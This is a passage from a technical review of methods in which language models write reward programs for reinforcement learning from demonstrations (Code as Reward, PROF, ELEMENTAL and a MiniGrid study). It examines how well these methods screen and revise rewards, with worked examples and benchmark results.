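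Mahmud and colleagues tested the method on five small simulated tasks with 60 random seeds. More recordings from the same source stopped helping after 128 trajectories for the simpler rewards and 1,024 for the neural ones, but explanations continued to improve the result. In a coin-collecting game where colours were misleading, explanations raised the average return from 0 to 29.1, close to the best possible 29.3. One kind of explanation gave the size of each feature's influence but not its sign, and on the dog-walking task it led to worse results than no explanations. The Hopper comments, which call a penalty a bonus, could mislead a reader in the same way.

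These experiments had no reported human testers, and no later study seems to have given people generated reward code with known faults and counted how many they found. Such a study could also compare readers who see the model's comments with readers who see only the code, since the comments were helpful for the timer but misleading for Hopper.

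## Screening reward programs without training an agent: Code as Reward and PROF

Running a reward program on a recorded attempt takes a fraction of a second, while training an agent with that program can take hours. Some systems therefore use recordings to reject bad programs before training an agent. GRACE's fitness score compares single states, *Code as Reward* (Venuto, Islam and colleagues, 2024) counts how many attempts contain a given event, and *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares the total rewards of whole attempts.

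### A check for each sub-task

Code as Reward (February 2024) used GPT-4 through its web interface. The model receives one picture of the start of a task and one of the finished task. It guesses the goal, lists the important objects and divides the task into sub-tasks. For each sub-task, it writes scripts that find the relevant objects by colour and shape, and a script that returns True once the sub-task is complete.

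The scripts then run on two expert trajectories and 100 random ones. A sub-task passes if both expert trajectories complete it and fewer than 10% of the random ones do. If it fails, the model gets much the same retry prompt whatever went wrong.

This screen caught some mistakes. In a grid world with a key and a locked door, GPT-4's first check counted the key as picked up whenever the agent was near it. The agent came that close in 43% of the random trajectories, so the check failed, and GPT-4 replaced it with one that tests whether the key has disappeared from the picture. In a robot-arm task, a script merged all the blue blocks into one shape, whose centre lay inside the target area too often. GPT-4's checks for the final goal failed between two and six times per environment before one passed, and a script to find an M-shaped object failed 11 times.

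Venuto and colleagues also describe a mistake that the screen would miss. If the task is to put several red blocks into bowls and the script detects only one of them, the expert still passes the check and the random agent still rarely does. They suggest requiring that the check first succeed near the end of the expert trajectory. This would catch the block-counting error, because the expert places one block well before the last. A reward that ignores the order of the steps would still get through, because it is first given at the very end of a demonstration.

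The resulting rewards made learning faster. In 8 × 8 Door-Key, the grid world that Zhou and Li used, an agent with the sub-task rewards learned to reach the goal within a million steps, while one with only the environment's reward did not. Success rates also rose on two tasks where a simulated arm pushes or slides a block to a target. But the grid-world agents received the sub-task rewards on top of the true reward, so these results show that the extra rewards help exploration but don't show whether they would specify the task correctly on their own.

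A third experiment came closer to testing the rewards themselves. Venuto and colleagues ran them on recordings of four policies for a robot arm: an expert, two versions that acted at random 30% and 50% of the time, and a fully random policy. The rewards clearly separated all four on one task, but on the other two, the expert and the 30% version scored about the same. The weaker policies were all weak because they acted at random, so the experiment didn't test whether the rewards could detect a competent policy with the wrong goal.

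### Does the reward enforce the order?

Venuto and colleagues assembled the final reward by hand. It divides the total equally among the sub-tasks, stores a flag for each one, and starts checking the next only when the current one is complete, so the agent is rewarded for them in a fixed order. In Door-Key the order makes little difference, because the agent can't open the door without the key.

The two-door task shows what the arrangement would miss. Each check uses the current picture and may compare it with the first one, but it has no record of what happened in between. Suppose the agent opens the blue door and then the red one. Opening the blue door earns no reward, because the program is still checking for the red one. When the red door opens, the agent gets its first reward. One step later, the program checks the blue door, finds it open and gives the second reward.

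In the layout from the earlier example, the expert opens the red door at step 5 and the blue one at step 11, and the reverse route takes only eight steps. With half the reward for each door and the discount factor of 0.99 that Venuto and colleagues used in their grid worlds, the expert's return is 0.923 and the reverse route's is 0.918. The expert's return is higher only because its first reward comes earlier. In a layout with a longer detour, the wrong order would have the higher return. To enforce the order, the reward program would also have to check that the blue door is still shut when the red one opens.

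The order of the list is also a guess. GPT-4 received only the first and last pictures, and the last one shows two open doors regardless of which opened first. The expert trajectories contain the order, but the screen tests each check separately, so it doesn't verify the order.

### Comparing whole trajectories

Later in 2024, *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues) introduced CARD, a system that uses comparisons between trajectories to revise reward code. CARD checks whether a program gives successful attempts a higher average reward per step than failed ones. If too few comparisons are correct, CARD skips the training run and gives the language model the attempts that the program scored wrongly. It still has to train one agent at the start to generate the attempts, and it needs the true success test to sort them into successes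 and failures.

PROF, from November 2025, needs neither. It is for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything new. The recordings have no rewards, and their quality varies. For the expert trajectory, Sun and colleagues chose the recording with the highest true return or, in maze tasks, one that reached the goal.

PROF gives the language model, GPT-4o in most experiments, a description of the task and of every number in the state. It does not give the model the expert trajectory, which it uses only to rank programs. The description makes the inference problem much easier than GRACE's. According to the Hopper description, for instance, the main part of the reward is positive for moving forward and negative for moving backward, which is close to a summary of the benchmark's own reward.

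### How PROF ranks candidates

Let R(τ) be the total reward that a candidate program gives to trajectory τ. PROF first sets a threshold λ slightly above the expert's total:

λ = 1.01 · R(expert) if R(expert) is at least 0, and 0.99 · R(expert) if it is negative.

The 1% margin is there because the dataset may contain other attempts as good as the expert's. PROF then makes 10,000 noisy copies of the expert trajectory by adding small random errors to the recorded observations and actions. It leaves the last step alone, because that step often shows whether the attempt succeeded. The candidate's score is

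S = ½ · [ share of dataset trajectories with R ≤ λ + share of noisy copies with R < λ ].

A score of 1 means that no recording and no noisy copy beats the expert by more than the margin. The expert need not beat them, because a tie also counts in the program's favour, so the test is easy to pass. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that every recording of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, lasts 1,000 steps. A useless program that gives a constant reward of 1 per step therefore gets a perfect score, because every trajectory totals 1,000, below the threshold of 1,010.

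Adding a large enough constant to any reward has the same effect on these recordings, because it brings all the totals within 1% of each other. So a reward for running backwards could get a perfect score. PROF rescales the chosen reward to a fixed range before training, which removes the constant but still rewards running backwards. A stricter rule requiring the expert to win outright would reject such programs, but it would also penalise a correct program whenever the dataset contained a second good attempt.

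### Three candidates for the two doors

Suppose there are 100 recordings besides the expert's. The agent reaches the red door in 40 of them, and in 30 of those it stays beside the door longer than the expert's three steps. In two of the 100, the agent opens the blue door and then the red one. It never opens them in the correct order. Doors stay open once opened, and the noise is too small to change which doors are open or which cell the agent is in.

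| Program | Pays 1 | Share of the 100 recordings it pays | Code as Reward | PROF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NearRed | At every step beside the red door | 40% | Rejects | 0.85 |
| OrderBlind | Once, when both doors are open | 2% | Accepts | 1.00 |
| OrderAware | Once, if blue opens when red is already open | 0% | Accepts | 1.00 |

Both screens catch NearRed, but neither can distinguish OrderBlind from OrderAware. PROF's programs receive only one step at a time and have no memory, but that limit doesn't prevent the distinction, because OrderAware can compare the doors before and after the step on which the blue door opens.

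OrderBlind gives each of the dataset's two near-misses a reward of 1, the same as the expert, and PROF accepts the tie. Even a thousand more wrong-order attempts would leave OrderBlind's PROF score at 1.00. With GRACE's fitness, a single near-miss is enough to put OrderBlind slightly behind OrderAware. Code as Reward falls in between, since it would reject OrderBlind once ten of the 100 attempts opened both doors in the wrong order.

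PROF does have an advantage if OrderBlind gives reward at every step while both doors are open. A wrong-order attempt then keeps collecting reward after the second door opens, and its total exceeds the expert's. OrderBlind's score falls to 0.99, below OrderAware's. Code as Reward would still accept OrderBlind because it checks only whether the event happens.

### Revising the code

PROF starts with five candidates. Each round of revision then works as follows:

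1. Pick the programs with the highest and lowest scores in the pool.
2. Show both to the language model, labelled as chosen and rejected, and ask it to explain the choice.
3. Ask it to turn the explanation into suggestions, and then to rewrite the better program accordingly.
4. Do this five times independently and add the new programs to the pool.

After the last round, the program with the highest score supplies the rewards for training. The prompt includes the code of the two programs but not their scores or any trajectory, so the model has to infer from the code alone why one did better. GRACE's prompts are more informative because they list the states that a program scored badly. If PROF compared OrderBlind with NearRed, nothing in the prompt would suggest that order matters.

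The best score in the pool can never fall from one round to the next, but the trained agents eventually got worse. The table gives the total benchmark scores of agents trained on the top program after each number of rounds. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100 on each dataset.

| Rounds of revision | Walking and running robots (9 datasets) | Four-legged robot in a maze (6) | Robot hand (8) |
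|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 686.4 | 397.8 | 129.2 |
| 1 | 724.8 | 405.8 | 124.4 |
| 2 | 719.1 | 409.4 | 150.1 |
| 3 | 700.0 | 404.4 | 130.6 |

Sun and colleagues call the decline reward hacking and trace it to particular lines of code. In one maze task, the third round added random noise to the reward for moving forward. The program's ranking score rose, but the agent's benchmark score fell from 75.8 to 71.0. That drop is within the variation between runs, but the noise has no plausible benefit. In a door-opening task, the model added an input for the previous action, which PROF never supplies.

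The main results use one round for the walking and running robots and two for the other tasks, the settings with the best results in the table. Someone with no reward to test against couldn't have chosen them this way.

### Results on D4RL

D4RL is a standard collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues replaced its rewards with those from each method, then trained agents with the same offline algorithm, implicit Q-learning (IQL). Two of the rival methods, OTR and SEABO, reward behaviour for resembling the expert trajectory. SEABO finds the expert step most similar to each recorded step and gives a higher reward the closer the two steps are.

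| Tasks | True reward | OTR | SEABO | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots (9 datasets) | 692.4 | 675.8 | 713.3 | 724.8 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (6) | 378.0 | 384.0 | 400.8 | 409.4 |
| Robot hand (8) | 116.4 | 122.2 | 153.6 | 150.1 |

PROF leads narrowly on the first two groups. Nearly all of its 11.5-point lead over SEABO on the walking and running robots comes from one dataset, hopper-medium-expert, where PROF scored 108.3 and SEABO scored 97.5. This dataset is also one of a few where Sun and colleagues adjusted the range of the rewards to improve performance, although they note that SEABO's scaling varied between tasks too.

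On the robot hand tasks, the PROF paper reports an average improvement over the true reward of 102.3% for PROF and 52.2% for SEABO, but SEABO has the higher total score. The average weights each task's percentage gain equally, including a 400% gain on one task where the score rose from 0.1 to 0.5 out of 100. Measured by total score, the improvement is 29% for PROF and 32% for SEABO.

Rewarding resemblance to the expert worked clearly better than PROF on hopper-medium, where SEABO scored 80.9 and OTR 74.2, compared with 65.9 for PROF. SEABO also did best on both pen-twirling datasets and on one of the large mazes. Sun and colleagues suggest that hopper-medium contains few different ways to succeed, so copying the expert works well. Copying actions directly, without any reward, did much worse than PROF overall, totaling 466.7 on the walking and running robots.

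The choice of language model made little difference. On the three HalfCheetah datasets, PROF's totals were 179.6 with GPT-4o, 180.7 with DeepSeek V3 and 177.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 178.3 for the true reward. With another offline algorithm, TD3+BC, PROF's total rose to 195.3, ahead of the true reward's 185.9. In the TD3+BC run on halfcheetah-medium, the agent trained on PROF's reward scored 54.3, while SEABO's agent scored 45.9 and the best recording in the dataset scores 45.0. PROF's agent ran faster than any example it had, which is good evidence that the rewards do more than describe the expert.

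### Better than the benchmark's own reward

With IQL, agents trained on PROF's rewards had higher total scores than agents trained on the true reward in all three groups. Sun and colleagues conclude that PROF's rewards are more comprehensive and that the ranking selects those closest to what the expert intended. But D4RL computes its scores from the true reward, so on this benchmark PROF's rewards can be easier to learn from but not more faithful to the objective, as with GRACE on OpenDoorLoc. In the maze tasks, for instance, the true reward is given only for success, while PROF's programs reward progress.

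The code that Sun and colleagues print for walker2d-medium-replay, a two-legged walking task, shows how little a good policy proves about the details of a reward. The agent trained on this program scored 82.4, against 73.8 with the true reward, but the program has at least four faults:

- It penalises a torso height above 1.0, because the prompt gave that as the upper limit. The benchmark's code allows heights up to 2.0. A robot with its torso at 1.5 loses 1.25 at every step for a healthy posture.
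- A term for "change in x-coordinate" uses the robot's speed instead of its position, so it rewards acceleration.
- A penalty for large swings in speed compares the new speed with half the old one. A robot moving at a perfectly steady speed v loses v/2 at every step, and one that halves its speed loses nothing.
- A penalty for abrupt changes in action compares the joints with each other at a single moment, not with their earlier values.

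These faults do little harm because the program also adds five times the forward speed to the reward. At a steady speed v, the speed terms total 5v − v/2, so walking faster still raises the reward. The faults would matter more in a task where the robot had to stand tall or slow down.

The printed program for the maze task antmaze-medium-diverse looks worse. It gives a reward of 5 for each metre moved along the x-axis, wherever the goal is. Getting one metre closer to a goal ten metres away adds only 0.3, and reaching the goal adds no bonus. The agent trained with this program still scored 75.8, against 70.0 with the true reward.

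Offline training can conceal faults like these. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents on D4RL and another benchmark, many of them with rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the true reward with its sign reversed. On some datasets the agents performed well anyway. Offline algorithms avoid actions whose consequences the recordings don't show, so the agent has an incentive to stay in situations that the recordings cover. In the Hopper recordings, an attempt ends when the robot falls, so the agent can stay in those situations for a long time only by staying upright and hopping. In effect, the agent maximises the wrong reward only among behaviours that the recordings support, and if those are all good, the reward has little effect on performance.

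Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured the effect of a constant reward with a different offline algorithm. On halfcheetah-medium, agents earned an average return of 4,096 when trained with the true reward and 3,984 when trained with a constant one. On hopper-medium-replay, the constant reward did slightly better, at 1,127 against 1,046. So in that experiment, the constant reward that PROF's ranking can't reject on HalfCheetah would have lowered the return by only about 3%, and the mistake would have been hard to detect from the agent's score.

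This doesn't explain all of PROF's results. Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards generally did worse than the true one on the medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker, which mix recordings from many policies. PROF had some of its highest scores relative to copying actions on these two datasets (96.6 against 18.1, and 82.4 against 26.0), so its rewards probably contributed there. Li and colleagues recommend training on deliberately wrong rewards as a control, to separate the reward's effect from the data's. Sun and colleagues varied the number of rounds, the language model and the algorithm in their ablations, but didn't include this control.

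The same effect could hide the flaw in an order-blind reward. If the red door is opened first in every recording where both doors are opened, an offline agent has no example of the reverse order. It may open the doors correctly under OrderBlind, and the flaw would appear only when someone used the same program to train an agent that can explore.

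## Correcting a reward by watching the agent it trains: ELEMENTAL and a MiniGrid study

GRACE uses the trained agent's attempts only as extra negative examples. Other systems describe the agent's behaviour to the language model and prompt it to correct the reward.

*ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2025) uses a vision-language model to list what might matter in a task and IRL to work out how much each item matters. Chen, Moorman and Gombolay first released the system in November 2024 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Most of their experiments used GPT-4o.

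### Three phases

In the first phase, the model receives the simulator's code, a text description of the task and a picture of a demonstration. For walking and running tasks, the picture overlays successive poses, while for tasks that involve handling objects, it shows four key frames picked by robotics experts. The model then writes a Python function that computes a list of numbers, called features, from the current state. For a running robot, these might be its forward speed and how upright it is. If the code fails to run, the model gets the error message and up to three more attempts.

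The second phase gives each feature a weight and trains an agent on the weighted sum. The third runs that agent, averages each feature over the agent's behaviour and over the demonstrations, and sends both sets of averages to the language model, which revises the feature function. Chen and colleagues ran three rounds. The loop needs no success test, but like PROF it starts from a written description of the task, so the demonstrations don't have to convey the whole objective.

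### Fitting the weights

Let φ(s) be the list of features in state s and θ the list of weights. The reward is θ·φ(s), each feature times its weight, added up. If Φ(τ) is the sum of φ(s) over a trajectory τ, the trajectory's total reward is θ·Φ(τ). Maximum-entropy IRL, the method that ELEMENTAL adapts, assumes that an expert is more likely to follow trajectories with higher totals:

P(τ | θ) = exp(θ·Φ(τ)) / Z(θ),

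where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·Φ) over all possible trajectories. The method looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The log-probability of one demonstration is θ·Φ(τ) − log Z(θ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the average of Φ under P itself. The direction of improvement is therefore

g = (average Φ in the demonstrations) − (average Φ under P).

The weights stop changing when the two averages agree. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the result as the maximum-entropy (most random) distribution that matches the expert's expected features.

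Summing over every trajectory of a robot is impossible, so ELEMENTAL trains a policy on the current reward and uses its behaviour for the second average. With the learning rate that Chen and colleagues chose, each update is

θ ← θ + g/‖g‖₁, followed by θ ← θ/‖θ‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The weights start out equal and go through five updates per round.

### A feature that nobody wrote

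No choice of weights can make up for a missing feature. In the corridor from the background section, an agent that starts in cell 3 opens its first door on the third action and its second on the eighth, whichever door it opens first. The table lists the totals of four possible features for each of the two routes.

| Feature | Expert, red first | Learner, blue first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
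| Both doors open | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of doors open | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Red door open | 6 | 1 | +5 |
| Blue door open while red is shut | 0 | 5 | −5 |

If the model writes only the first two features, both routes have the same Φ, so their total rewards and probabilities are equal for any θ. If the learner settles on the reverse order, g = 0 and the fitting stops. The third phase can't correct this either, because it compares the learner with the demonstrator on the same features, where they match exactly.

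The third feature does show the difference, and fitting raises its weight. But rewarding every step with the red door open also rewards an agent that opens it and stands still. The fourth feature is better, because a negative weight on it penalises only the wrong order. ELEMENTAL could use this feature, but its feature functions have no memory, so none could capture the order in the version of the corridor where the doors spring shut.

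*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for a teacher whose learner perceives only some of the relevant features. Demonstrations alone generally can't guarantee that the learner does reasonably well under the true reward, so the teacher also has to tell the learner about features that matter.

Some of the advice in ELEMENTAL's prompt could undo a correct feature. When the demonstrator and the learner differ a lot on a feature, the prompt suggests rescaling, rewriting or discarding it. In the two-door task, that difference is the evidence of the fault. If the feature were discarded, the remaining averages would agree, but the reward would still ignore order.

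### What the weights mean

Chen and colleagues show two rounds of their humanoid task, in which a simulated robot must run as fast as possible. These are the averages and weights from the first round.

| Feature | Demonstrator | Learner | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed, divided by 10 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.693 |
| Uprightness | 0.94 | 0.99 | −0.107 |
| Facing the right way | 0.91 | 0.99 | −0.201 |

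The reward penalises the robot for standing upright and for facing the right way. The demonstrator presumably does not object to either, but the slower learner was straighter than the demonstrator, so the fitting penalised both to bring it closer to the demonstrations. The weights therefore partly reflect the learner's mistakes, like the comments in GRACE's Hopper program. Someone who read the weights as the demonstrator's preferences would get two of the three signs wrong.

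The negative weights are also odd given the formula for g, which uses totals over an episode. The learner's episodes lasted 691 steps on average and the demonstrator's 1,000, so the learner's total for uprightness was lower, and the formula would raise that weight. The code may compare averages per step instead, which would hide the robot's early falls, though the model received the episode lengths separately.

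For the second round, the model rescaled all three features and added sideways speed. Rescaling a feature doesn't make the reward sensitive to any new behaviour, but it changes how strongly the feature influences each update. The learner's speed rose from 4.0 to 5.0, against 5.7 for the demonstrator, its episodes lengthened to 932 steps, and the weight on uprightness became positive. The model had added sideways speed to penalise it, but the demonstrator moved sideways more than the learner did (2.31 against 2.05), so another update would push that weight towards rewarding sideways movement.

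### Nine simulated robots

The main experiments used nine tasks from IsaacGym, a robot simulator, with five demonstrations per task from agents trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives each method's score in the best of three runs. Higher scores are better, and the units differ between tasks. "One round" leaves out the third phase, and "unrelated picture" replaces the picture of the demonstration with one of random behaviour, such as a robot falling over. The weights still come from the real demonstrations in both picture tests.

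| Task | True reward | Eureka | ELEMENTAL | One round | No picture | Unrelated picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 260.14 | 215.91 | 233.92 | 114.66 | 178.68 | 269.46 |
| Ball balance | 461.90 | 454.18 | 464.40 | 153.52 | 304.58 | 352.53 |
| Quadcopter | −0.27 | −0.22 | −0.30 | −0.93 | −1.01 | −1.07 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ant | 7.00 | 6.88 | 8.49 | 5.05 | 8.16 | 7.13 |
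| Humanoid | 5.07 | 3.78 | 4.70 | 3.65 | 4.49 | 3.93 |
| ANYmal (four-legged) | −0.03 | −4.24 | −0.83 | −1.71 | −1.41 | −1.07 |
| Allegro hand | 23.70 | 11.12 | 22.97 | 0.02 | 18.52 | 20.75 |
| Shadow hand | 0.15 | 0.00 | 2.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2.33 |

ELEMENTAL beat Eureka on eight of the nine tasks, by 42.3% on average. That average counts the Shadow hand as a 100% improvement because Eureka never produced a reward that ran there. Without that task, the average is about 35%. ELEMENTAL took longer, at 168 minutes per task against 68 for Eureka. IRL without the model's features failed on most tasks, so the features help.

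The evidence that the picture helps is weaker. On the Shadow hand, the score was 2.33 with an unrelated picture and 0.03 with no picture, which is hard to explain except as luck. Chen and colleagues report averages over the three runs only for Ant and its variants. On the standard Ant task, ELEMENTAL averaged 6.80 with the picture and 7.03 without it. When the ant had to run backwards, ELEMENTAL averaged 7.41 with the picture and 6.02 without it, while Eureka averaged 3.51. The backwards task is a useful test because GPT-4o may have memorised IsaacGym's public rewards, which don't fit that task.

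Chen and colleagues also measured the correlation between each learned reward and the true one, which tests fidelity more directly than a policy's score. ELEMENTAL's correlation was at least 0.97 on five tasks and higher than Eureka's on seven. On the Shadow hand it was only 0.31, even though ELEMENTAL's agent scored far higher than one trained on the true reward. Two rewards can also correlate highly and still differ in a rare case, such as when the doors open in the wrong order.

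Removing the third phase hurt performance on every task, often severely. This could be because comparing the learner with the demonstrator repairs the reward, or because the full system gets two more attempts at writing the features. Chen and colleagues didn't test a version that starts afresh three times, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

### Rewards written from video

A video can replace the feature averages. *Language-Model-Assisted Bi-Level Programming for Reward Learning from Internet Videos* (Mahesheka, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used short online clips of a spider, a dog and human athletes. Gemini 1.5 Pro describes a clip, and GPT-4o writes a reward from the description. After each training run, Gemini compares a video of the robot with the clip and lists problems, and GPT-4o revises the code. This repeats for up to five rounds.

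GPT-4o never receives either video, so any condition that Gemini leaves out of its description is lost, as a missing feature is in ELEMENTAL. The first prompt makes omissions more likely by allowing only the three most important components and requiring them to be easy to implement.

The robots still learned recognisable movements, such as a crouch before a spider's jump. The system beat Eureka on all five tasks and did about as well as a version in which a person gave the feedback. An expert tuned the scoring function by hand to match the clips, and ten people also rated the resemblance. The comparison with Eureka on the split-landing task may be unfair, because the fitness function printed for Eureka adds up how far the legs are from a split, without a minus sign. If the experiment used this code, Eureka was searching for rewards that keep the legs out of a split.

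*MA-ROESL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made the loop faster. GPT-4 Vision writes rewards from selected frames of a video and evaluates the resulting behaviour. The first policies are trained in simulation, and their recordings are reused. For later candidate rewards, the recordings are relabelled with the new reward and a policy is trained on them offline. Only the best policy goes back to the simulator for fine-tuning. This cut the average training time for four gaits of a four-legged robot from 14.49 hours to 4.54.

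The system picks the frames with the most movement rather than evenly spaced ones, which for a bounding animal happened to show the front legs in the air but missed the rear legs' movement. Even with better frames, the robot's movements were uneven between one rear leg and the opposite front leg, which the researchers attribute to the limited view in the video. Because the model works by comparing videos, it can't correct errors they don't show.

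### Failures measured in a grid world

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, first released May 2026) starts from written task descriptions, not demonstrations, so it doesn't test whether a model can infer intent. It is still useful here because it measures failures and repairs with controls that the ELEMENTAL experiments lack. Its main tasks come from MiniGrid, and most of its experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

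The generated function receives the environment's true reward and adds bonuses to it, so the correct objective is always part of the reward. It also has a memory that lasts for one episode. Wang and colleagues found two common kinds of failure and a rarer one:

- **Reward flooding.** Small payments at every step swamp the reward for success. One function for Door-Key paid 0.02 for each forward move. Fifty such moves earn as much as MiniGrid's highest reward for reaching the goal, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time.
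- **Misread interface.** The code treats an action number as the wrong action, or reads a field that doesn't exist. When the prompt described the interface completely, automatic checks of the accepted functions found no such errors.
- **Weak shaping.** The bonuses are too small to guide the agent. This was rare, and hard to tell apart from a training run that failed for other reasons.

To detect these failures, the system trains an agent for 500 episodes and applies simple rules. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the system warns the model of reward hacking. If both numbers are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping is too weak. A third rule detects stalled learning, but it requires more than 1,000 episodes, so it never applied in these runs. The model then gets its code, the numbers, the warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, and writes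 a new version. This happens up to three times, but stops early if the agent succeeds 95% of the time.

In one Door-Key run, the first version of the reward gave the agent 0.01 for every step it held the key, and the agent succeeded in 29% of episodes. Later versions removed that reward and tried bonuses for exploring. The last version removed those bonuses but kept one-time rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, plus a penalty for standing still too long. The agent trained on it succeeded in 99% of episodes.

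### Gains and harm

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over ten runs. "Hand-written" is a reward with bonuses designed by a person.

| Task | No added reward | One attempt | Up to three revisions | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
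| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

The gains on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor are large, and extra training doesn't explain them. Agents without added reward reached only 4.7% and 12.9% when trained for as many episodes as the revised version used in total. But on LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better without a generated reward, and revision recovered only part of the loss. LavaGap results varied widely between runs, so the size of the harm there is uncertain.

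The KeyCorridor result is also fragile. A five-run repeat of the same procedure reached 55.2%. Removing the field that describes events in words raised this to 86.8%, apparently because the model had written overly specific rules based on those descriptions. In a three-run test, KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers switched off the reward-hacking warning, which suggests the warning had been causing harmful revisions.

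### Feedback or extra attempts

Wang and colleagues tested which part of the feedback matters. When the model got only the numbers and a request for improvement, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. When it also got the fixed list of common mistakes, but no warnings about its own code, success was 87.6% and 70.7%, respectively. So most of the improvement over the numbers alone came from general advice the model could have been given before it wrote anything.

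A stricter experiment gave both sides that advice and a full description of the interface. In each pair of runs, the revised version started from the same function as the single attempt.

| Model | Task | One attempt (%) | Revised (%) | Difference, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2 | 94.6 | −5.5 to 43.8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 | −40.3 to 30.5 |
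| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1 | 99.9 | −0.3 to 26.7 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 | 3.7 to 29.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5 | 99.6 | −0.8 to 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 | −25.1 to 51.9 |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons. Ten pairs are too few to detect a moderate effect, so this isn't evidence that revision does nothing. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, revision improved four pairs and left six unchanged. With only four pairs that differ, the lowest p-value the test can give is 2/2⁴ = 0.125, or 0.75 after the correction, which is the value the study reports.

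Simply trying again is a strong rival. On DoorKey-8×8, nearly all the variation came from which reward function the model happened to write. Ten functions trained with the same random seed differed by a standard deviation of 47.5 points, while one function trained with ten seeds varied by 0.3. In other words, a function usually either works or it doesn't. If 58.3% of functions work, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts works is

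1 − (1 − 0.583)³ ≈ 0.93.

Wang and colleagues ran this test by choosing the best of three independent functions after a short trial, and reached 92.3%. The same calculation for four attempts gives 97%, close to the 97.6% reached with an original function and three revisions. On KeyCorridor, four attempts should give about 78%, while revisions reached 86.7%, so feedback may help there. The best of three reached 60.1% on that task, but with ten runs the gap could be due to chance.

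They also tested a mixed strategy with the same number of model calls and training episodes as the full procedure. The model writes two reward functions from scratch, then revises the better one twice using only the numbers. With Haiku, this strategy reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for revision with warnings. The warnings had no visible advantage, though neither difference is significant.

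Showing that feedback from the learner repairs a reward therefore requires a comparison with the same number of fresh attempts made without that feedback. ELEMENTAL's test of its third phase lacks this comparison, as do GRACE's ten rounds on simulated robots.

A better policy doesn't prove that the reward has become more faithful, either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward with EPIC, which ignores potential-based shaping. A distance of 0 means the two rewards have the same optimal policies. On ten robot-arm tasks, three of the four methods started at about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. The benchmark's reward contains its own shaping, so a greater distance from it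 doesn't always mean a worse reward.

### Without a success signal

Both of the working MiniGrid warnings depend on the success rate, as does choosing the best of several attempts, but demonstrations don't supply one. An agent that trains on the order-blind reward from cell 4 of the corridor and always opens the blue door first earns a high reward but never succeeds, so the first warning would catch it at once. Without a success test, only the high reward would be visible, and a correct reward could produce that too.

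In Wang and colleagues' study, the simulated running robots had no success test, so the software recorded a success rate of zero in every episode, while average rewards were around 2,000. The system warned of reward hacking in every round, and the model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. A replacement rule that checks whether the reward is still rising stopped the false alarms but didn't clearly improve results. The rule also tests only whether the agent is learning, not whether it is learning the right task.

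A vision-language model can judge success instead if it has a description of the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares two versions of the same search, one that ranks rewards by the benchmark's reward and one that ranks them by the model's ratings. The two versions came first and second among eight methods over 21 tasks, so the model's ratings work fairly well as a substitute. They are probably less reliable when success is hard to see. Even human ratings of the videos correlated only weakly with the benchmark on humanoid tasks (0.26), compared with 0.78 on the robot-arm tasks.

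When only demonstrations are available, one easy check is to compare the learner with the expert on features that the reward doesn't use, such as features the language model suggests in a separate request. In the two-door task, counting the steps when the blue door is open and the red one is shut would reveal the wrong order even if the reward didn't account for order. The check can raise false alarms, because a learner may differ from the expert in ways that don't matter, such as walking more slowly.

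## Adding instructions and preferences to the demonstrations

The sentence "open the red door first" states the condition that GRACE's score can't detect in eight demonstrations. Recordings show how an expert acts, while words and comparisons can show which parts of that behaviour matter. Three recent systems use this idea, but only one produces code. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) trains a neural network on demonstrations paired with instructions. Demo2Reward, the system in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, uses demonstrations to rewrite the prompt of a vision-language model, which then gives the reward directly. *ICPL* (in-context preference learning; Yu, Tan et al., 2026) has a language model write reward programs from a task description instead of demonstrations, then improve them using people's choices between videos.

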